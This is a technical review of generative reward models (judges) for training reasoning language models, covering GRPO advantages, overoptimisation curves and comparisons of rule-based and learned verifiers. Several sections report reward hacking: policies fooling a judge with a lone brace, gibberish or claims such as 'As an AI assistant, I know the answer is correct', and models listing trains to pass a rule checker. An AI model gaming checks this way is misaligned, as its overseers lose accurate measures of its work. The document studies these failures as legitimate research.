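# Generative Reward Models for Language Model Reasoning: Gains, Reward Hacking and the Reliability of Judges

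## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads another language model's answer and gives a verdict on it, either as text or as the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes". Developers can sample several answers to a question and keep the one the judge scores highest, a procedure called best-of-N. They can also use the verdicts as rewards in training, so that the model being trained, called the policy, learns to write more answers that score well.

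Learned rewards are older than judges that write out their reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates their use in language model training to around 2022 and to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions are used to reward the policy. The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 used a simpler method, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on a piece of code. This requires a known answer or a test suite. Much of the interest in learned judges comes from tasks that have neither, or where checking by program is too crude or too expensive.

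### The training loop

The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is typical. The trainer draws a batch of questions, and the current policy writes a group of answers to each one (64 in DeepSeek's run). A reward model scores every answer. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then writes answers to the next batch of questions. DeepSeek used about 144,000 mathematics questions.

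Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too sharply. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of any single token (a word or piece of a word). The policy also incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much its probabilities differ from those of a reference copy of itself.

In the simplest version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update carries no information about which line of the solution led to the reward. Rewarding an answer therefore makes its other features, such as its length, its tone or a stock phrase at the end, more likely along with the mathematics.

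DeepSeek's researchers compared training on answers sampled from the current policy with training on answers sampled once from the starting model. The two performed similarly early on, but training on the current policy's answers did clearly better later. However, sampling from the current policy also means that the judge reads a different population of answers at the end of a run than at the beginning. An offline test measures a judge on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't capture this change. The researchers noted that an old reward model may not be good enough for the current policy, and in one variant they kept retraining it on the policy's newest answers, mixed with 10 percent of the older data.

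### What can do the scoring

The scorer that needs the least compute is a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer known to be correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward, which is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs unit tests instead. Such checks are predictable but narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer ignores the steps, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the full reward.

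A discriminative verifier is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text, estimating the quality or correctness of an answer. It needs no hand-written rule and can score answers even when no reference answer exists. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) object that the score comes without an explanation, and that retraining a text model to produce it can worsen the model's performance on data unlike its training set.

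Generative reward models keep the text output. The trainer can read the probability of a "yes" token, or let the judge write an assessment first and take the verdict from the end of it. A judge used in the second way is called a reasoning judge. A person can inspect the written assessment, but generating one for every answer in every group takes time, and Liu and colleagues list latency among the main practical drawbacks.

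Both kinds of learned evaluator can work with or without the reference answer. A judge that has the reference mostly has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent, such as 0.5 and one half. Otherwise, it has to work out whether the answer is right, which on a hard problem may be about as difficult as solving it.

Designers also choose whether the judge scores one answer or compares two. For single answers with right-or-wrong labels, the standard training loss is cross-entropy, which penalises the model most when it is confident and wrong. For pairs, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability.

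A judge that picks the better of two answers can be swayed by the order in which it sees them. Pan and colleagues list this position bias among the known faults of AI feedback, along with self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own. To address position bias, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show the judge each pair in both orders and drop the pair when the two verdicts cancel out.

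### From scores to advantages

GRPO needs one number per answer. If r stands for the rewards of a group, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant below the line, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so that a group with identical rewards does not cause a division by zero. The older method, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would take.

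Now suppose the question is hard, the policy writes eight answers, and all eight are wrong. A perfect judge rejects them all. Every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and apart from the drift penalty the question leaves the policy as it was. If instead the judge slips once and accepts one of the eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The false positive gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65. The seven answers that the judge correctly rejected get about −0.38 each. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

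With rewards of 0 and 1, everything depends on the share of accepted answers in the group, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes as q. An accepted answer gets √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of eight:

| Answers accepted | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
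| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This is useful when there is one correct answer among eight failures, because the policy should learn from that answer. But the formula cannot distinguish a rare correct answer from a single false positive, and on questions the policy cannot yet solve, every answer the judge accepts is a false positive.

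Larger groups strengthen the effect. In a group of 64, a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of √63, or nearly +8. Larger groups also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. A judge with a false positive rate of 2 percent, meaning that it accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, would probably look excellent in an offline test. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is about 15 percent when there are eight and about 73 percent when there are 64.

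The clipping rule and the learning rate limit how far a single large advantage can move the policy. Whether the judge's errors resemble one another matters much more. If it accepts wrong answers for unrelated reasons, the resulting updates point in unrelated directions and should mostly cancel over thousands of questions. But if the wrong answers it accepts all end in the same confident sentence, each update makes that sentence more likely, so the policy writes it more often and the judge has more chances to accept it.

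### Reward hacking and ordinary unreliability

That second pattern is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws, without the improvement it was meant to measure. According to Wang and colleagues, Skalse and co-authors define the term more strictly, using it only when optimising an imperfect reward makes performance on the true objective worse.

The looser definition seems more useful, because a judge's score can rise without quality falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an optimiser revised a prompt and the share of explanations that passed an AI judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised prompt had picked up vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change. The optimiser revised only the prompt and trained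 no weights, but the same thing can happen in a training run, and somebody watching only for a decline in quality would miss it.

A model can hack a reward without intending to and without representing the judge's weakness internally. It is enough that training favours answers that score well. As Wahi notes, an error that is rare in the starting model's answers can become common after optimisation.

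A judge can be unreliable even without reward hacking. It may err at random, or favour long answers or whichever answer it reads first. Researchers can measure these flaws on a fixed set of answers before training starts, whereas reward hacking is a change in the policy and requires an optimiser. A judge's bias can lead to reward hacking when the policy controls the feature the judge favours. The policy controls the length of its answers, so it can learn to exploit a length bias. It doesn't control whether its answer appears first or second, so under random ordering a position bias mostly adds noise.

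### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of reward model overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers had often seen optimisation against a learned reward go wrong, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But charting the effect would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

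The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and went down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance one can go before the score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In their set-up, the drift penalty acted much like stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score for a given amount of drift.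 They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Their discussion of causes helps distinguish noise from exploitable error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, well-behaved random noise, optimisation partly selects for lucky noise. When the noise and the gold score have equal variances, half of any rise in the proxy is a rise in the gold score. The gold score still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise cannot cause the downturn. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the downturn to features that predict quality in the proxy's training data but not elsewhere. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy ends up writing answers so long that more length no longer makes them better.

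Later experiments have found the same curve with newer rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a policy on questions from outside its training set, using a reward from a judge that worked through a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

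How far one can optimise against the proxy before the peak depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the attainable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation does not raise the limit. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about equally well. If the square-root form is right, adding data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, increases √log M by only about 40 percent. They optimised by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, so the law has not yet been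 tested by training a policy.

This rise and fall is not inevitable. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. The outcome depends on where the errors fall relative to the answers that optimisation favours. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy has to be accurate among the highest-scoring answers, and its average error over all answers is a much weaker guide to the outcome. A single overall accuracy figure from an offline test is therefore less informative than accuracy among the highest-scoring answers.

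### The same question for generative judges

Each of Gao's proxy reward models outputs only a number. A judge that can reason about an answer might be harder to fool, and it may be the only affordable source of reward on tasks that no program can check. Its mistakes are also hardest to notice on those tasks. Researchers can check a judge's verdicts on mathematics problems against known answers during a training run, but they can only compare its verdicts on short stories with those of another judge or a panel of readers.

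Raychev and colleagues studied Gao's question in generative judges, using stories as the task. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had drawn more votes, and used it as the gold judge. It was correct on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which named a winner immediately while others reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often in the offline test than those that answered immediately.

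Reasoning judges were mostly worse sources of reward than judges without reasoning. The researchers trained policies with online DPO, which uses pairwise verdicts directly and makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. They then rated the policies on a chess-style Elo scale using the gold judge's preferences. The judges without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, and the gap averaged 126 points across all eight. The 95 percent interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight. In one comparison, a policy trained against a reasoning judge rose to 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. Training the judge further did not reliably help either. One reasoning judge was a better source of reward when its training was stopped at 79.2 percent offline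 accuracy than when it continued to 82.3 percent.

These results do not establish that reasoning makes judges exploitable, because the two groups of judges were also trained differently. The judges without reasoning learned to copy labelled verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. The gold judge was from the same Qwen3 family as all the others and also answered without reasoning, so its preferences may have been closer to those of the judges without reasoning. Some of the outputs it rated highly look suspicious. In one setting, 94 percent of the outputs from the best policy trained without judge reasoning began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues gave a sample of the outputs to a different and much larger judge, the policies trained without judge reasoning won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which group was better. No human readers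 rated the stories.

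## Choosing between rules, classifiers and generative judges when the answer is known

Many of the questions that developers use to train reasoning models have a correct answer. Developers can then use a rule-based verifier, a discriminative verifier, a generative judge or some combination of them to compare the model's answer with the reference answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules, classifiers and generative judges, first offline and then as rewards. For the offline test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from models of different strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

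### What the rules reject

Huang and colleagues ran three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99 percent or higher for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted, was lower. The verifier that mainly compares strings averaged 86 percent recall and fell to 78 percent on the hardest dataset. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92 to 93 percent. The researchers later used one of these two, from Hugging Face, in training, so the often-quoted 86 percent figure overstates how many correct answers the verifier rejected in their own training runs.

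Some of the rejected answers were correct but written in a different form from the reference. In one case, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference used the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the model wrote out the equivalent formula.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match by rule. If the same happens within a training run, the rules will reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves. The rules did much worse outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, the three verifiers had recalls of 35, 47 and 58 percent.

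A verifier's reliability depends heavily on the particular program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. The auditors also found that a supposedly exact checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

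When the rules reject a correct answer and accept another one in the same group, the update makes the rejected one less likely. This wastes a good solution, but the policy can often adapt. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) explains that a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the false rejections while still improving at the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese.

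### Using a judge only on rejected answers

If the rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, a judge only needs to check the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid verifier that works this way. Their judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in verification. On its own, it recognised only about 76 percent of correct answers, partly because small reasoning models can overthink easy cases. Adding it to the Hugging Face rules raised recall from about 93 to 96 percent but lowered average precision to 98 percent. On the hardest dataset, precision was 95 percent.

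They then trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset, using eight answers per question and no KL penalty. The model averaged 41.0 percent across six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 after training with the hybrid. The judge added 25.7 percent to the training time. Both scores come from the best checkpoint of a run, and a 2.3-point gap between two runs would not be convincing alone. But a hybrid with a different judge also beat the rules on two other training sets, by 1.9 points in mathematics and 3.6 on graduate-level science questions.

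An invented example shows how the hybrid changes the reward. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right. The rules accept 258 of the right answers, a recall of 86 percent, and none of the wrong ones. The judge then reads the other 742 answers, 42 right and 700 wrong. With a recall of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, it accepts 21 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. In total the hybrid accepts 293 answers, of which 279 are right, so precision falls from 100 to about 95 percent.

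Two in five of the answers that the judge added are wrong, because it reads so many more wrong answers than right ones. The proportion changes with the strength of the policy, even when the judge's error rates stay the same:

| Right answers among 1,000 | Accepted by the rules | Right answers added by the judge | Wrong answers added by the judge | Precision of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 7 | 18 | 84% |
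| 300 | 258 | 21 | 14 | 95% |
| 700 | 602 | 49 | 6 | 99% |

So a hybrid is riskiest early in training, or on questions too hard for the policy. The error rates in the example are realistic for this kind of judge. On rejected DeepScaleR answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 70 percent. About 7 percent of those answers were correct, which implies a false positive rate of 1 to 2 percent.

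Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on the kind of error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proposes J, the true positive rate (recall) minus the false positive rate, as a test of whether a model can learn from a noisy reward. Noise mostly slows learning when J is above zero, but at zero or below, more training does not help and may do harm. In the first example, the rules alone have a J of 0.86 and the hybrid has 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91, so the hybrid is the better reward despite its lower precision. Its J would remain higher until the judge's false positive rate reached 7 percent. In practice, the threshold should probably be stricter, since the paper also found that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J.

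Some judges would fail this test by a wide margin. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on a standard mathematics benchmark. In the example, that would add 235 wrong answers. The measurement comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), in which Cai, Wang and colleagues use a judge more cautiously. They send a sample of the rejected answers to a small model to estimate how often the rules are wrong, then adjust the size of the policy updates to compensate. According to Gupta and Joshi, this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward with real verifiers, about as much as the hybrid gained.

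J is calculated as if errors were random, so it is the same whether the 14 wrong answers have nothing in common or share a symbol that the policy can learn to exploit.

### A more accurate judge that made a worse reward

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve their hybrid by fine-tuning the judge. They had it write several assessments of each answer, kept the ones whose verdict matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of these. In offline evaluation on answers the rules had rejected, the judge's average recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent.

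It was worse as a reward. Training looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the reward rose sharply. The researchers also had GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and that score fell steeply as the reward rose. Benchmark accuracy collapsed too. The run's best checkpoint, which came before the collapse, scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 achieved with rules alone.

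In most of the exploits, the policy's final answer was either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". The judge wrote that this answer was correct because it was a set containing only 0.3, and such a set is equivalent to the number. The 0.3 appeared only in the reference. When the answer was gibberish, the judge copied it out and then declared it equivalent to the reference. A person could easily spot the mistake in the judge's written reasoning, but the policy received only the verdict.

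The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, also a mathematics dataset, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's at around step 400, and the policy scored 55.5, against 58.7 with the rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best score on the science questions was 35.9 percent, below the 36.4 percent it scored before training.

To test how general the weakness was, the researchers built an attack set from 471 questions and 13 types of worthless answer, including symbols, gibberish and claims such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". The table shows selected results, given as the percentage of these answers that each judge accepted. The general-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for *General-Reasoner*, and xVerify is a family of verifiers that give a verdict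 without reasoning.

| Judge | Symbols | Gibberish | Claims by an "AI assistant" and similar | Average of all 13 types | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 | No |
| The same judge after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 | No |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
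| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Not tried |

These acceptance rates make the exploit less surprising. If a policy answered every question with a random symbol from the attack set, the fine-tuned judge would accept nearly 30 percent of its answers, about the same share as for the honest policy in the invented example. A policy that already solves half its questions gains nothing by answering every question this way, but on a question it cannot solve, an accepted brace earns the full reward.

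The attack results do not fully explain which judges were exploited. Before fine-tuning, the small judge accepted symbols almost as often as it did afterward, and gibberish about twice as often, yet the training run that used it showed no sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit it. This seems incomplete, since a policy that started from the same base model did exploit the fine-tuned version. Chance may have contributed, because the policy has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. The prompts may also have mattered. In the offline tests, the prompt for untrained judges included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The longer prompt for trained judges lacked this instruction, and the exploited judge also received that prompt during training.

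Fine-tuning did not always make a judge exploitable. The general-verifier is also a fine-tuned generative judge, and it was the most accurate one in the offline test, with 90 percent precision and 86 percent recall on rejected answers. In training it reached 57.0 on DeepScaleR and beat the rules on both other datasets, without visible hacking. All the hacking in these experiments came from one fine-tuned judge, which failed three times. These failures show that higher offline accuracy can go with a worse reward, but not that it usually does.

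On average, larger judges accepted fewer of the answers that contained no solution, but even large general judges sometimes accepted them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics accepted 12.0 percent, ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

### Subjects where rules rarely work

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that many subjects have reference answers that no simple rule can match. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied school mathematics questions and college examination questions from at least 48 subjects. By their count, only 60.3 percent of the mathematics questions and 45.4 percent of the college questions had a single-number answer that rules can verify.

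The judge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its training data are 160,000 answers, with their verdicts, from an earlier run that trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the Qwen model's verdicts. The judge therefore learned from answers the policy gave as it changed during training, including answers with formatting mistakes. It reads the question, the reference and the last step of the solution, and outputs only yes or no. The reward can be either this verdict or the judge's underlying probability.

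With yes-or-no rewards from the judge and one standard training algorithm, the policy scored 63.0 percent in mathematics and 28.1 percent across the other subjects, compared with 58.5 and 26.3 percent with rules. Using the judge's probabilities as rewards instead raised the score in the other subjects to 30.0 percent, perhaps because borderline answers are more common there, but probabilities made no difference with another algorithm. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the judge-trained policy improved from 30.8 to 35.0 percent across subjects, while the rule-trained policy fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent.

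That comparison favors the judge. The rule accepted an answer only if it contained the reference text, and the mathematics references in the test set averaged between 34 and 54 words. A correct answer will seldom repeat that much text word for word, so a better rule might have closed part of the gap. The judge had also been trained to copy the verdicts of the same 72-billion-parameter model that did the final evaluation. That model agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa above 0.86), which makes a large error unlikely, but a weakness the judge inherited from it could raise both the reward and the test score.

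Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from websites, covering fields from physics to finance, and filtered them with Google's Gemini models. They trained a model called general-verifier on Gemini's answers and verdicts to write out its reasoning before answering true or false. It can recognise, for instance, that 4.9 newton metres of work equals 4.9 joules, a match that the rules rejected. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, the rules accepted 22.2 percent and general-verifier 78.7 percent. This is a large gain in recall, but the sample cannot be used to measure false positives because it excluded answers that Gemini rejected.

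Their headline gains are large. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.7 to 58.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most of this probably comes from reinforcement learning and the new questions. When Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each checker and changed nothing else, the judge's advantage was smaller:

| Benchmark | Generative judge | Rules |
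|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Mathematics | 50.4 | 50.0 |

The rule-trained model stopped improving on MMLU-Pro at around step 60 while the other kept improving, so a longer comparison might have shown a wider gap. A longer run would also have given the policy more time to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and this one ended long before the point at which Huang's judge failed on the mathematics datasets. The reward in *General-Reasoner* also included a useful safeguard, a deduction of up to half a point when an accepted answer was much longer or shorter than the reference, which reduces the reward for long gibberish.

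A developer can also train without a checker. The method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to give the reference answer a higher probability after its own reasoning, so there is no judge to fool and no second model to keep in memory. The paper reports results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA and mathematics that match or exceed those of training with a model-based verifier. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that when a question has one correct answer, the method is equivalent on average to rewarding exact matches. It therefore shares the main weakness of rules, which is that they give too little credit to a correct answer in different words.

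### Rules can be gamed too

Rules can reject too much, but they can also be fooled, as judges can. A rule is only safe if passing it requires what the developer wants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a program that runs exactly as its designers wrote it and still rewards the wrong thing.

Their tasks describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many differently written rules can be correct, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains. Some answers were open lists, and others were lists written to look like rules.

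To catch these answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and run the check again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models that probably had no reinforcement learning with checkable rewards never took the shortcut. This alone doesn't establish that such training causes the shortcuts, because the closed models' training methods are only presumed, and two of the three open Olmo models that had such training also took none. The third, which had been trained for longer than its predecessor, took 13.

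The controlled experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames things. In the first run, the two checkers' scores rose together until around step 250. The original checker's score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. So the flawed check was enough to cause the shortcut, at least on this one kind of puzzle, and a few extra lines of checking prevented it.

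Experiments with deliberately planted errors help explain when a checker's false positives become serious. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that false positives with an easily learned trigger can stop progress, or make performance collapse if the trigger also conflicts with solving the task. On a set of arithmetic tasks, Gupta and Joshi report 85.6 percent accuracy with a clean checker, but only 0.6 percent when the checker accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", which can precede a correct solution. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

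In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer in parallel. Compared with training on the exact reward, one over-lenient verifier reduced the true reward in every repeat run, and a second reduced it further. In these cases, as with Huang's judge, the checker reliably accepted a wrong answer that the policy could easily write.

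### Whether to prefer discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules where they have both high precision and high recall, using a hybrid of rules and a model where they don't, and choosing a discriminative verifier over a generative one as that model. Their results support the first two recommendations well, but the third relies mainly on evidence from xVerify.

In the attack test, the two xVerify models the researchers tried accepted 0.1 and 0.4 percent of the worthless answers. The researchers then put the 3-billion-parameter version into the hybrid and repeated the DeepScaleR training. At all seven checkpoints they list, up to step 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Final accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, was 21.7 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for the best of their other DeepScaleR runs.

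They offer two plausible explanations. The first is that a generative judge writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text, as in the example of the set containing 0.3. A discriminative verifier has no such step. The second is that a discriminative verifier is trained mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore style.

Still, this is a single training run with one verifier, one policy and one reported benchmark. AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 1.3 points is less than half a problem. Besides lacking written reasoning, xVerify has twice as many parameters as the exploited judge, different training data and much better offline accuracy, at 90 percent precision and 78 percent recall on rejected answers. Any of these other differences could have protected it. The attack set may also favour xVerify, because the researchers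 developed the attacks from patterns that had fooled a judge with written reasoning, and different patterns might fool a classifier.

Other evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report a different study in which xVerify was far more accurate than the Hugging Face rules offline but improved on them by only 0.8 points when used as a reward. They also describe process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and typically write no reasoning. Policies have exploited these too, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71 to 31 percent. The reward models that Gao and colleagues over-optimised in 2022 also output only a number. So leaving out written reasoning is not enough to protect a reward model from exploitation. Giving the model a reference answer and a narrow question to decide about it may matter more.

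The boundary between the two types is also less clear than the advice implies. Su and colleagues call their judge generative, but it outputs only a yes or no, and Huang classifies xVerify as discriminative because it does the same.

For mathematics with short answers, rules followed by a small classifier are a sensible first choice. The classifier takes little compute to run, and the one training run that used xVerify went well. Recommending classifiers in general would require training two verifiers from the same model on the same labels, one with written reasoning and one without, and then training several policies against each. The policies should not all be Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used.

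## Building a judge that reasons before it scores

The judges in Huang's experiments could see the reference answer. A judge without one has to find any mistakes in a solution by itself, so written reasoning should help more. Many later judges build on the method in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024).

In one of their examples, a word problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, and to Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20 percent cheaper as a bundle. A model's solution ignored the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that Tim saves $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier went through the solution step by step, calculated the correct bundle price and gave a score of 0.0015.

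### From a "Yes" token to an averaged score

The simplest version of the method involves no written reasoning. The judge reads the problem x, the solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token:

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Zhang and colleagues trained this judge by ordinary next-token prediction on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the correct one-word verdict. It did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better, so changing the output format gained little.

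They gained more by having the judge write a rationale v, a step-by-step check of the solution, before answering:

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, v, I)

Two rationales for the same solution can lead to different scores. The researchers therefore sampled K of them, normally 32, and averaged:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ, I)

Averaging verdicts reduces the effect of one unlucky rationale, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most rationales share. Suppose a judge misses a certain error in 30 percent of its rationales and wrongly answers "Yes" each time. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, the average of 32 independent verdicts will usually fall within about 0.08 of 0.3, which is clearly on the side of "No", the correct answer. If the judge misses the error in 60 percent of its rationales, averaging more verdicts makes the wrong answer more likely.

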